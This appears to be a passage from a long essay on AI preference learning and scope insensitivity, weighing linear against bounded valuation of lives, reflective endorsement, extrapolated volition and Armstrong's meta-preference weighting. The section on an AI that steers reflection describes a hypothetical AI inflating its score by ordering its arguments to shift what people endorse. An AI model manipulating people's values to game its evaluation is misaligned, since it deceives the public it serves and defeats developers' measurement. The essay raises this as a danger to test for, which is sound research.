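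People's concern for their own survival also supports the linear answer in some gambles. In the earlier choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and a 2 percent chance of saving 100,000, suppose the 1,000 would be picked at random from the same 100,000. Each person then has a 1 percent chance of survival with the certain rescue and a 2 percent chance with the gamble, so all 100,000 would prefer the gamble if they considered only their own survival. An AI with square-root utility would choose the certain rescue, against the preference of all 100,000.

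This unanimity disappears if the AI already knows whom the certain rescue would save. Those 1,000 people would strongly object to swapping certain survival for a 2 percent chance, and the AI would need some further reason to override them. People might also want to avoid an outcome in which nobody survives, but each would have to want this enough to give up half of their own chance of living.

Adding up people's own wishes also requires normative assumptions. Someone has to decide that one resident's survival counts as much as another's. They also have to decide whether to include the third column, since counting altruistic concern gives more weight to people with many well-wishers. If the learner leaves that column out, the sum is exactly linear.

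The argument is strongest for an AI that acts for the public. An AI that acts for one donor has to infer what that donor values, and the wishes of the people at risk matter to that inference only if the donor cares about them. The shoppers in Georgia may well have cared about what happened to the birds, but the birds couldn't make offers themselves.

### Value that rises near extinction

The right curve may be neither linear nor concave. In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), Slovic describes two ways people arguably ought to value saving lives. The first is linear aggregation, which he derives from the idea that every life has equal value.

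The value of saving lives adds up linearly only if each life saved adds the same amount, regardless of how many others are saved. Valuing everyone equally doesn't guarantee this. A score equal to the square root of the number of people saved treats everyone alike, since replacing one survivor with another leaves it unchanged, but each additional person saved adds less to it.

In Slovic's second model, large losses of life are disproportionately serious because they threaten the survival of a whole community. In *Valuing life*, Slovic applies the model to the point where further deaths would wipe out a group or a species. The value of each life rises as that point approaches.

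A utility curve that is concave in the number of survivors produces the rising curve, even though the rising curve looks like the reverse of concave utility. Suppose a people numbers 10,000 and an AI values the square root of the number still alive. The first 1,000 deaths reduce that value by 5.1, and the last 1,000 reduce it by 31.6. Two people can therefore hold the same view but draw curves that bend in opposite directions, because one is counting deaths prevented and the other survivors. A learner needs information about which number a person had in mind before it can interpret the bend.

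A simpler explanation is that people value lives linearly and also value the group itself, along with its language and customs. To separate these two values, one could ask people about a case where the last 1,000 speakers of a language move abroad and their children grow up speaking another. Nobody dies, but the language disappears. If people think this is a serious loss, part of the extra value near extinction comes from the language, and the learner shouldn't account for that part by increasing the value of each life.

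### Whether to trust intuitions about large numbers

Many people feel strongly that some large totals matter less than linear aggregation implies. Part of the dispute is whether such feelings are evidence of anything.

The philosopher John Broome thinks our intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable, because even excellent philosophers have no intuitive grasp of tens of billions of people. He compares them to bridge builders, who could once judge a log by eye but needed theory when they started building with steel and concrete. Huemer makes the same point about time. People would hardly be more enthusiastic about a billion years of some pleasure than about a million, though they know a billion is a thousand times longer. People also underestimate how quickly small quantities build up. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be about 18 million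 miles thick, but most people guess less than a hundred feet.

Huemer uses this to defend what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. For example, adding up welfare makes 100 million people at a welfare level of 3 better than a million people at a level of 100. Huemer thinks people reject the conclusion partly because their feelings depend on the average level of welfare and hardly at all on the size of the population.

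In *Intuitions about large number cases*, Pummer (2013) defends such intuitions. He first points out that some claims about large numbers need no special powers of imagination. Anyone can know that 7 billion mild pains are worse than 100,000 of the same pains, because more pain is worse. Likewise, nobody has to picture 200,000 birds to know that saving them is better than saving 2,000. Imagination becomes a problem when people compare different things, such as birds and dollars.

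Pummer then considers whether enough mild hangnail pains, each lasting a minute and felt by a different person, could be worse than one person's two years of excruciating torture. Many people think that no number could be. Pummer grants that they can't properly imagine billions of years' worth of hangnail pain, and asks what they would think if they could. His argument extrapolates from smaller amounts:

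1. People judge the torture worse than 4 years' worth of hangnail pain, and also worse than 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 years' worth.
2. Many of them don't become less confident as the number rises.
3. If some larger number would change their minds, their confidence should drop as they get closer to it.
4. So probably no number would change their minds, even if they could imagine it.

If this is correct, the badness of mild pain has a ceiling relative to torture, which linear aggregation doesn't allow. But scope insensitivity would also produce steady confidence. Slovic reports that people's compassion can start to fade with as few as two lives, so they may not respond properly even to numbers as small as 64 or 128. And if the tipping point were 10 million years, 128 years would be only about 0.001 percent of the way there, and the drop in confidence would be far too small to notice. Pummer thinks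 people would lose some confidence, but that is hard to believe for a change this small.

Mogensen (2022) also rejects the sceptical view. *Against Large Number Scepticism* concludes that neither the arguments of Broome and Huemer nor the survey evidence of scope insensitivity makes a convincing case for dismissing intuitions about large numbers.

Even if the sceptics are right and a learner should give little weight to how people feel about 200,000 birds, that only removes some of the evidence that value levels off. It doesn't add evidence that value is linear. Broome advises relying on theory for large numbers, but the theories disagree.

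### Theories in which lives do not simply add up

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) compares theories of how good a world is. In an additive theory, the value of a world is the sum of f(w) over everyone in it, where *w* is a person's lifetime welfare. f can be concave, so that a given benefit matters more for someone who is badly off. Even then, giving the same benefit to twice as many equally badly off people is twice as good, just as it was with gifts of $1,000.

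Non-additive theories judge a world by something other than its total welfare. Average utilitarians use its average welfare. Variable-value theories usually work like a sum when the population is small and like an average when it is large.

These theories offer little support for flat offers, because they depart from linearity mainly when a choice changes how many people ever exist. Suppose *N* people ever live, and a rescue raises the lifetime welfare of *n* of them by *d* each. Average welfare rises by nd/N, which is proportional to *n*. An average utilitarian should therefore think that saving a thousand existing people is a thousand times as good as saving one, as long as the rescue doesn't affect who is born later.

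The theories differ more about creating people. Tarsney and Thomas imagine 10 billion people with a welfare of 1. One option raises everyone's welfare to 2, and another leaves them as they are and creates new people with a welfare of 1.5. An average utilitarian prefers the first option however many people the second would create, since the second option's average would always be below 1.5.

But this calculation leaves out everyone the choice doesn't affect. Suppose a trillion other beings exist with an average welfare of 0, and the second option would create 100 billion people. Raising the welfare of the existing 10 billion now gives an average of about 0.02, while creating the new people gives about 0.14, so the average utilitarian switches to the second option.

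Tarsney and Thomas prove that this happens quite generally. Adding a person with welfare *w* to a background population of *Z* people with average welfare *c* changes the average by

(w − c) / (Z + 1).

If *Z* is enormous, adding a second or a thousandth person hardly changes the denominator, so each contributes almost the same amount. Average utilitarianism then gives nearly the same rankings as an additive theory that adds up each new person's welfare minus *c*. Variable-value theories approach the same additive theory, and many egalitarian theories approach different additive theories.

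An exception is a theory that ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person's welfare a fixed fraction of the weight given to the previous person's. With a large background population, this theory gives practically unlimited priority to the worse off. It also implies that adding one excellent life can make the world so much worse that no number of even better lives would make up for it, which Tarsney and Thomas say "seems crazy to us".

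They estimate that the real background population is very large, with at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals having lived since the dinosaurs died out, compared with fewer than 10^10 humans alive today. Weighting animals by both lifespan and number of cortical neurons, so that a mouse counts for less than a person, still leaves the equivalent of about 10^13 people.

A defender of non-additive theories could instead ignore the past and count only people whom present choices might still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that two people who accept this rule and know the same facts can work against each other just because they act at different times. The first to act may create an unhappy person so that the second, who has to include that person in the average, makes a different choice. Both would have preferred an outcome they could have reached by cooperating.

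This doesn't show that lives add up at every scale. Tarsney and Thomas cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain something like 10^52 lives if humanity spreads through space. All the mammals that have ever lived are a negligible background next to that number, so additive and non-additive theories could disagree again. Tarsney and Thomas think that distant civilisations may supply an even larger background, but they are much less confident of this than of their figure for mammals. So for an AI whose choices affect how many people will ever live, the difference between adding lives up and averaging them could depend on whether distant civilisations exist.

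## Reflective endorsement as a standard

Moral theories disagree about how lives add up, so a preference learner might leave the question to the people it serves. It could ask what they would still approve of after learning the facts and thinking the matter through, which is their reflective endorsement. For scope insensitivity, the argument goes like this:

1. A person's real preference is what they would endorse after informed reflection.
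2. After such reflection, people would reject their own insensitivity to numbers.
3. So the learner should correct it.

Reflective endorsement is appealing as a standard because the correction would come from the shoppers and not from a programmer's ethics. But the learner still wouldn't know what to correct the offers to, since people can reject offers that barely rise with quantity without deciding that offers should rise in proportion to it.

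### Ideal preferences and extrapolated volition

Philosophers have long defended ideal-preference accounts, which hold that a person's good depends on what they would want under ideal conditions, such as full information and clear thinking. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommend these accounts for very powerful AI. They argue that a powerful machine would produce results nobody wants if it followed any existing moral theory to the letter. For example, a machine that maximised pleasure might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience forever.

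The best-known version for AI comes from Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In the simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his "volition" is box B even though his decision is box A. Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should work out the volition of humanity as a whole by predicting what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured in each other's company. People's own wishes would also determine which of their desires the AI counts and how it interprets them.

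A shopper who offered $88 to save 200,000 birds might change the figure if they knew more, for example that other shoppers offered about the same to save 2,000. Being closer to the person they wish they were could also change it. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but sincerely believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition. A shopper who feels no more for 200,000 birds than for one, but wishes they did, is in a milder version of Fred's position.

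Yudkowsky describes three ways a prediction like this can be unreliable. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, spread is how unpredictable the result is, and muddle is how far the person's wishes contradict each other. Many shoppers would probably agree quickly that 200,000 birds deserve more than $88, so the distance is short. It would take much more argument to persuade them to give up saving 1,000 people for sure in exchange for a 2 percent chance of saving 100,000.

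When people disagree, the AI considers how strong and clear their preferences are, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, the AI leaves options open. If that course is too chaotic overall, a young AI stops or calls a programmer instead of guessing. Within two days, Yudkowsky reconsidered the rules on agreement and made them optional, because requiring compromise could make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace. A later essay, *What I Think, If Not Why*, describes the plan as overlaying all the views humanity might reach on reflection and looking for what has the most coherent support.

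### A rational agent hidden inside the person

Economists have a version of this idea. When a person's choices are inconsistent, many behavioural economists treat some of them as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, trapped in a shell of faulty psychology. Nobody has explained how this inner agent would reason, or why its preferences would be complete and consistent.

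In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who had been given a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes hardly seems to justify the difference, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Imagining a better reasoner may not settle what a person would endorse on reflection. Infante and colleagues describe Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is at the front of the counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, total recall and perfect self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how good the cake tastes, but those facts may still not determine which is better overall. If they don't, SuperReasoner feels the same pull as Joe towards whichever is at the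 front, and breaks no rule of reasoning by following it.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. Saving 2,000 birds when the same money would save 200,000 looks like the same kind of mistake. Deciding how many dollars a bird is worth is more like valuing the mug, because no fact about the world determines the answer. Reflection could therefore be a good guide to which rescue to fund but a poor guide to how much to spend.

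Their criticism also applies to the idea that people value each bird equally but compress large numbers. Some economists propose that a doctor acting for an unconscious patient should take the patient's past answers about risky treatments and correct them for distorted probabilities. Infante and colleagues object that people in such surveys have just read the true probabilities and would repeat them correctly if asked, so they only choose as if they believed something false. Likewise, a shopper who had just read about 200,000 birds would not say there were 2,200. This is a fair reason not to treat the compression as a false belief, although someone can know a number and still fail to take it into account.

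The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can attribute purified preferences to people without supposing that those preferences already exist in their heads. He calls them "an account, which the agent can affirm or dispute" of what matters most to that person (quoted in Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, 2020). Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledged in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they were attacking. Another reply, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, separates procedural rationality (roughly, how people reason) from structural rationality (whether their attitudes fit together). It argues that purification requires only structural rationality, and therefore no inner agent.

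These replies work best when the person can consider the corrected preference and accept or reject it. They help less when the reflection would take years of education that nobody will go through. If the only test is whether preferences are consistent with each other, someone who values saving lives by the square root of their number passes as easily as someone who counts each life equally.

Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, which they call regularisation. An economist who needs consistent preferences for a model can adjust the data to fit, without claiming to have discovered what people really want. The designer of a preference learner could do the same, since an AI that maximises expected utility needs some curve. That would be honest, but the justification for the curve would then come from the designer rather than the shoppers.

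*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* rejects the standard more completely. If people build their preferences from reasons and values, even well-informed preferences are the wrong target. The paper proposes that an AI should instead meet the standards of its role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. An AI that dispatched ambulances would follow agreed rules about numbers of casualties, regardless of how a human dispatcher felt about the thousandth casualty. But the negotiators would have to decide how much the numbers should matter, and they are presumably as scope-insensitive as anyone else.

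### What people do when they see their inconsistencies

Whether people would reject their own scope insensitivity is partly an empirical question. In the closest experiments, researchers show people that their choices about gambles for money break a rule of expected utility theory, then let them revise those choices.

Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, first tried this on himself with the Allais paradox, which involves two choices:

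- $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing.
- An 11 percent chance of $500,000, or a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million.

Savage faced two choices and preferred the certain money in the first and the bigger prize in the second, which no utility function for money allows. He then pictured each choice as a lottery with 100 tickets. Within each choice, the two options pay the same on 89 tickets, so only the other 11 can matter. On those 11, both choices are between $500,000 for certain and ten chances in eleven of $2.5 million. Savage preferred the certain money, so in the second choice he switched to the 11 percent chance of $500,000, and he felt that this had "corrected an error".

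Infante and colleagues point out that Savage could have resolved the conflict in other ways. Someone else might have trusted the preference for the bigger prize and given up the certain $500,000. Savage's story shows that a person committed to the theory can find preferences that fit it, but not that those preferences were there all along.

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the principle behind Savage's argument, using hypothetical choices and only 29 people. They found that people who heard arguments against their choices often stood by them. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent experiments by Humphrey and Kruse support their findings.

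In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) got a result more favourable to the theory. They asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they wanted various rules to choose gambles for them. One rule was that if you choose A over B and B over C, you will choose A over C. Six of the rules were standard ones like this, and six were reversed to give the opposite advice (here, C over A). About 85 percent of people accepted each standard rule, and about 10 percent accepted each reversed one. The participants then made their own choices between gambles with prizes of up to $30. The researchers had picked these gambles because people often break the rules on them. People who had broken a rule they had accepted then saw the rule and their choices side by side, and could change either, both or neither.

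| Rule that the choices broke | Left both alone | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, in the lab | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Six reversed rules, in the lab | 33% | 35% | 20% |
| One standard rule, online | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| The same rule reversed, online | 41% | 22% | 31% |

The percentages are shares of violations, and in the few remaining cases people did something else. In the lab, people corrected their choices much more often than they gave up a standard rule, which suggests that many violations were mistakes by their own judgment. But people who had accepted a standard rule broke it at least as often as people who hadn't (30 percent of the time versus 24 percent, not a significant difference).

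Benjamin and colleagues gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Some choices were the same gamble described in two ways, and the researchers later showed students the pairs they had answered differently. Among the 237 students who took part in two sessions, inconsistent answers fell from 22.4 to 8.4 percent of the possible cases. Circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, fell from 38.1 to 5.3 percent.

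The students' average caution about risk, however, showed no systematic change, although the estimates were noisy. Reflection made their answers more consistent without making the curve any straighter. This is probably the most useful finding for a preference learner, because it shows that removing people's inconsistencies doesn't necessarily make their preferences linear. It doesn't show what would happen with lives, since there is no reason to expect the curve for retirement money to become straight.

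Herweg and colleagues suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design had made the standard rules look too good. They left out the reversed rules, which may make the standard ones look better by contrast, and let people revise all their choices about a rule at once. They also made possible reasons for breaking a rule easier to see. For example, one gamble had better odds overall but had a 20 percent chance of winning nothing when the other would have paid €30, and someone might reasonably want to avoid that regret. Among the 237 people in the main experiment, about 70 percent of the violations with a clear interpretation were intentional, meaning that people kept breaking the rule and ended up rejecting it. The other 30 percent were mistakes that people corrected.

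### How much of the revision is deference

People may also revise their choices because they think the experimenter wants them to. Nielsen and Rehbeck included the nonsensical reversed rules to measure this. In the lab, people treated the standard and reversed rules differently. Online, with 500 participants and a single standard rule, people revised their choices to fit the reversed rule as often as the standard one. The comparison isn't clean, because only a quarter of participants had accepted the reversed rule, and that quarter tended to understand the task less well. Still, a good part of the online revision probably came from confusion or obedience.

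Scores on a test of careful thinking also suggest that the revisions did not come mainly from insight. Online participants with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the standard rule in 36 percent of cases and dropped the rule in 17 percent. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27 percent and dropped the rule in 30 percent. If insight were the main cause, we would expect the better reasoners to side with the rule more often.

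As a different check, Benjamin and colleagues also let students revise pairs of answers that were already consistent. Students did so only 1.9 percent of the time, compared with 46.0 percent for inconsistent pairs. This rules out aimless switching, but a student who wanted to please the researchers would also have left the consistent answers alone. Benjamin and colleagues describe this pressure to please as the central limitation of every method of this kind.

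All these experiments concern money. A similar test for birds would show people their own offers of, for example, $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. They could raise the larger offer to $8,000, lower the smaller one to 88 cents, choose amounts in between, or keep both offers. How they revised would matter as much as whether they revised, since an AI that raised the larger offer would value each bird about 91 times as highly as one that lowered the smaller offer. To measure deference, the researchers could also show some people a reversed rule, such as "the more birds a plan saves, the less it is worth".

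Toma and Bell's survey comes closest to showing that people endorse linearity, because the typical answer was that value should rise in proportion to impact. But Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants often accepted a rule, made choices that broke it, and then kept both.

### "More lives matter more" is not linearity

Even if reflection leads everyone to agree that saving more lives is always better, the square-root and bounded curves fit that judgment as well as the linear one does. They also satisfy every standard rule in these experiments, because the rules restrict how a person combines utilities with probabilities, not the shape of the utility function. Someone could correct every mistake they made in Nielsen and Rehbeck's lab and still value the thousandth life far less than the first.

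Even sincere agreement that ten times as many lives matter ten times as much may cover only the rescues a person has in mind. Take the bounded function

u(n) = n / (1 + n/10,000,000,000).

On this curve, saving a million people is worth 999.9 times as much as saving a thousand. Someone who valued lives this way would endorse linear aggregation for any disaster that has ever happened. But saving a trillion people would be worth only about twice as much as saving ten billion, even though it is a hundred times as many people. A learner that inferred from the person's endorsement that their values were linear at every scale would be wrong about these very large numbers, which might matter a great deal to an AI planning for the distant future.

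People may also endorse a principle and then reject what follows from it. A person who agrees that every life counts equally may balk when told that this implies taking a gamble with a 98 percent chance of saving nobody. Either giving up the principle or accepting the gamble would count as reflection.

### Reflections that end in different places

The result could depend on which argument a person hears first. In the earlier choice between saving 1,000 people picked at random from 100,000 and taking a 2 percent chance of saving all 100,000, the argument for the gamble was that it doubles everybody's chance of survival. An argument against it is that it will almost certainly leave 1,000 people dead who could have lived. Someone who hears about the doubled chances first may later dismiss the worry about those deaths as squeamishness, while someone who hears about the deaths first may later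 dismiss the doubled chances as a trick with numbers. Each has heard both arguments, so requiring a person to be informed doesn't determine which conclusion is theirs.

Yudkowsky would call this dependence on the order of arguments "spread." If an AI simulated the person hearing the arguments in a hundred different orders, and the person endorsed the gamble after 60 of them, the AI could report the 60 percent but not a single settled preference. Yudkowsky would have the AI keep options open or stop and ask. That is sensible for decisions that can wait, but a rescue usually can't, and nobody would be saved if the AI let the deadline pass.

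The definition of reflection can have the same effect on a larger scale. Yudkowsky concedes that different reasonable starting definitions might settle into different final ones, each endorsed by the person who reflects under it. For example, if the definition gives the reflecting person a lot of training in probability, they may come to think such training is essential, but if it has them spend time with the families of disaster victims, they may come to think that matters more.

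People who have already reflected a great deal don't agree either. Huemer distrusts intuitions about large numbers, Pummer and Mogensen defend them, and Wei Dai guesses that careful thinkers would stop short of full linearity. Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify about half of their participants. Of these, 24 percent never broke a rule, 24 percent broke at least one and corrected themselves, and 52 percent broke at least one on purpose. Yudkowsky also thinks it unlikely that there is a single theory for everyone to find.

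This is no obstacle for an AI that acts for one donor, since only that donor's reflection matters. An AI that acts for the public has to combine the results of many people's reflection. Yudkowsky's rule that preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about gives an answer only after somebody has decided which option counts as doing something. If 60 percent of people would endorse the gamble and 40 percent the certain rescue, the minority could perhaps block the gamble. But the certain rescue takes away the only chance of survival for the 99,000 people it leaves out, so the rule could also be used against it.

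### An AI that steers the reflection

For an AI that has to satisfy people's reflective preferences, changing those preferences may be easier than satisfying them. Muehlhauser and Helm note that no machine can fully satisfy incoherent preferences, so a machine that maximised desire satisfaction might do better by rewriting people's desires. They cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who warns against an AI that "ensures that our values are fulfilled by changing our values".

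An AI could change what people endorse through conversation alone, without brain surgery. Suppose an AI can save 9,000 of 100,000 people, and its developers score it by the value it achieves as a share of the value of saving everyone, using whatever curve the public endorses after talking to it. With a linear curve, it scores 9 percent. With the bounded curve n/(n + 1,000), where n is the number of people saved, it scores 91 percent. The AI therefore gains by persuading people that the value of saving more lives levels off, and it could do so without saying anything false, just by choosing which argument to present first.

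Yudkowsky's proposal reduces this danger because the AI predicts what people would conclude and doesn't have to persuade them. If the prediction starts from people as they were before they met the AI, the AI has less to gain by influencing them. But it still has to choose which conversations to simulate, and people can't easily check a prediction about a discussion that never took place.

For small decisions, an AI could follow Yudkowsky's rule for friends, which is not to go beyond what the other person would readily agree to. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", his friend should accept that. A donation assistant could show the shopper both offers, explain the difference once and accept the answer. Yudkowsky doesn't extend this rule to very powerful systems. He thinks a genie that warned Fred about a deadly wish and then granted it anyway would be little better than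 a gun.

For larger decisions, developers could test how easily the AI's arguments move people. They could record people's views before the AI says anything, vary the order of the arguments, and have the AI argue for an absurd conclusion with some of the people. If people moved about as far towards the absurd conclusion as towards linear aggregation, their agreement with linear aggregation would be poor evidence of what they value.

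## Weighing preferences about one's own preferences

A preference learner may not need to predict where years of reflection would lead, because people already have meta-preferences, or wishes about their own preferences. Someone may want to be more generous, or to be free of bias. But a shopper who wants to be free of bias may never have heard of scope insensitivity, and might decide after reading about it that it isn't a bias. Another shopper may have no such wish now but would form one after learning the results of the bird survey.

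A person's present wish to be unbiased can also be outweighed, because it is only one of the things they want, and they may care more about trusting their feelings. If reflective endorsement is the standard, by contrast, whatever the person would endorse takes priority by definition.

The two standards overlap when a wish depends on future evidence, such as "if I heard a convincing argument for counting every bird equally, I'd want to do it". In *Conditional meta-preferences*, Stuart Armstrong says he generally thinks of meta-preferences as conditional in this way. A learner that followed every such wish through all its conditions would end up with extrapolated volition again, so Armstrong would count a conditional wish only if a short piece of information could satisfy its condition.

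### From mental pictures to weights

In 2019 Armstrong published a plan for turning one person's contradictory preferences, at one moment, into a single utility function:

1. Find the comparisons the person makes when imagining the world, and estimate how strongly they hold each one.
2. Group similar comparisons and extend them to situations the person hasn't considered.
3. Let the person's meta-preferences raise or lower the weights, then add everything up.

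Armstrong aims for an adequate result, not an ideal one. The method should remove preferences that rest on false beliefs, but it will still give a selfish person a selfish utility function.

Armstrong calls the comparisons partial preferences. Each contrasts two situations that differ in one respect, as in "I wish I were rich rather than poor". Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't reveal values, and Armstrong hopes to get around this by using comparisons that exist in the person's mental models. He acknowledges that treating these comparisons as the person's preferences is still a normative assumption.

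If Kahneman and colleagues are right that shoppers pictured a single oiled bird, the shoppers' mental model may not include the number of birds. Their partial preference would be "this bird clean rather than oiled", which is neither linear nor concave in the number of birds. The learner would have to use another source to determine how the value of saving birds changes with their number.

*Simple and composite partial preferences* describes a case in which ten firefighters could rescue a religious relic from the fire at Notre-Dame, with a 10 percent chance that all ten die. In deciding, Armstrong weighs the relic's history, the feelings of believers and the firefighters' youth, and treats a 10 percent chance of ten deaths as similar to one certain death. Armstrong calls this last step a meta-preference. On that reading, linear aggregation is a rule people want to apply to their feelings when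 they reason more carefully, and a learner that recorded only quick reactions would miss it.

To find partial preferences, the AI asks short hypothetical questions or predicts how the person would answer them. *One-step hypothetical preferences* describes this as a minimal extrapolation, because the AI asks what a person would think on meeting a new problem, not what they would think if they were smarter. Each question should be the first the person hears in a short period, perhaps a week, so that earlier ones don't influence the answer. Armstrong expects the questions partly to reveal preferences and partly to force people to form them.

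Armstrong's *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019) imagines someone pricing a small violin. The prices average about 5.5, but they vary with the time of day and with whether the question mentions that the violin is handmade. The person's meta-preferences help determine which answers to trust. In practice, an AI could ask only one or two questions before the questioning changed the person's attitude to the violin. One reader wondered why the later answers should be the distorted ones, since people's opinions usually improve as they think longer.

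The rule about short questions allows two ways of asking about the birds. Asking each person about one number, with no earlier questions, repeats the design of the mall survey and will probably produce the same flat offers. A single question that mentions both 2,000 and 200,000 birds is just as short and would probably produce steeper offers.

### When wishes about preferences change the result

Suppose a shopper's flat response to numbers has a weight of 10, and their wish to help in proportion to the number has a weight of 4. Their wish to be consistent halves the first weight and doubles the second. Their wish not to be bound to unlimited sacrifice then halves the second weight.

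| Meta-preferences the learner counts | Flat response | Help in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 |
| Consistency | 5 | 8 |
| Consistency and no unlimited sacrifice | 5 | 4 |
| No unlimited sacrifice | 10 | 2 |

The wish to help in proportion has the larger weight only if the learner counts the wish for consistency and leaves out the wish to avoid unlimited sacrifice. The weights also depend on how strong these wishes are. If the wish to avoid unlimited sacrifice cut the 8 by a quarter instead of a half, the final weights would be 5 against 6.

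The result also depends on whether the learner counts related wishes separately. The shopper might say both "I want to be consistent" and "I don't want a sad picture to decide for me". If the learner treats these as two wishes with the same effect, the weight on the flat response falls to 2.5 and the weight on the wish to help in proportion rises to 16, or 8 once the sacrifice wish is applied. If it treats them as one wish, the weights stay at 5 and 4.

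A person's wish to be consistent may not count against their flat response, since concave value is consistent too. The learner needs to know what the person means by "consistency" and "bias". If by "bias" they mean racial prejudice, their wish to be free of it may have nothing to do with how they value birds.

Disowning a preference is also different from wanting its opposite. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, an earlier version of the method published in 2018, Armstrong considers someone who wants to be slim but also wants to stop worrying about their weight. The second wish can reduce the first to nothing, but it doesn't create a desire to be fat. Similarly, a shopper who disowns their flat response hasn't thereby chosen linear aggregation. If consistency had only halved the 10 and left the 4 alone, the flat response would still have had the larger weight.

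### A larger weight may not decide the choice

The AI adds up weighted utilities, so a preference's influence depends on the scale of its utility function as well as its weight. In *Synthesising divergent preferences* (2019), Armstrong tends to scale each function so that the best and worst results the person could achieve differ by one unit of utility.

The earlier choice was between saving 1,000 people for certain and a 2 percent chance of saving 100,000. Suppose the bounded curve n/(n + 1,000), with a weight of 5, represents the flat response, and a straight line, with a weight of 8, represents the wish to help in proportion to the number of people. Suppose also that the best achievable result is saving 100,000 people and the worst is saving nobody.

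| | Weight | 1,000 lives for certain | 2% chance of 100,000 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded curve, rescaled | 5 | 0.505 | 0.02 |
| Straight line, rescaled | 8 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Weighted total | | 2.61 | 0.26 |

The AI chooses the certain rescue by a wide margin, even though the linear preference has more weight. The AI would choose the gamble only if the linear preference had more than 48 times the weight of the bounded one. The required ratio would rise to about 48,000 if the best achievable result were saving 100 million people, because the same 1,000 lives would then be a much smaller part of the linear scale.

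Other ways of scaling preferences give different answers. In *Toy model piece 2*, Armstrong imagines a world of 100 people in which more smiles are better but 95 or more are creepy, and scales each preference by the gap between the best world and the average one. The AI then stops at 94 smiles if the dislike of creepiness has more than about 0.4 percent of the weight of the wish for smiles. Scaling by the gap between the best and worst worlds would raise that threshold to 6 percent.

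A reader of *Synthesising divergent preferences* objected to best-to-worst scaling because an AI could infer different values for two people who differ only in what they can achieve. Armstrong mentions a more natural alternative, describing concrete examples and measuring how strongly people approve of each, but says it "doesn't allow us to overcome, eg, scope insensitivity". If people feel about the same about saving 2,000 birds and 200,000, a scale based on feelings will give both about the same value, however much weight those people give to helping in proportion to the number of birds.

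Armstrong is also reluctant to discard any preference entirely, since most imagined AI catastrophes involve utility functions that are too simple. On this view, the learner should keep some of the flat response even if the person mostly disowns it. But another reader pointed out that if one of a thousand weak preferences has an enormous maximum because of a mistake in its definition, the AI will pursue that one and neglect the rest. Armstrong agreed and suggested replacing the sum with a soft minimum, which gives the most influence to whichever preference is least satisfied.

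### Less weight for extreme situations

Armstrong's plan gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, where ideas that normally go together can conflict. *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* discusses a race bred to want slavery. Freeing them would go against what they want, but most people would rather nobody had created them. Armstrong proposes that an AI penalize such situations and avoid them unless the person's other preferences outweigh the penalty. He admits that this partly overrides the person, who may not share his caution, but defends the bias towards the status quo as prudent.

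Applied to numbers, the rule reduces the weight of the feeling that 2 billion deaths are hardly worse than 1 billion. It also reduces the weight of a linear rule that a person formed while thinking about rescues of a few dozen people. If both weights fall by 90 percent, weights of 5 and 4 become 0.5 and 0.4, so their ratio stays the same. But both lose influence relative to preferences that keep their full weight, such as a wish to avoid drastic action.

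But a linear rule might escape the discount. In *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, Armstrong says the AI should copy how people actually trade off their preferences, while letting universal moral principles limit what can happen in every situation. "Every life counts equally" sounds like such a principle, and if the learner classifies it as one, the rule could govern choices about billions of people. The rule loses most of its weight if the learner instead treats it as an opinion about billions of people.

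A situation can involve a large number of people without being distant in Armstrong's sense. He thinks a future with spaceships but today's morality is not morally ambiguous. By that test, an earthquake that threatens 10 million people is fairly familiar, because each of them could lose what any earthquake victim could. A plan to create a trillion digital minds is much stranger. The rule should therefore affect preferences about creating people more than preferences about rescuing them. Armstrong similarly says that someone can accept the arguments against scope insensitivity for existing beings but reject them for a supposed duty to create new ones.

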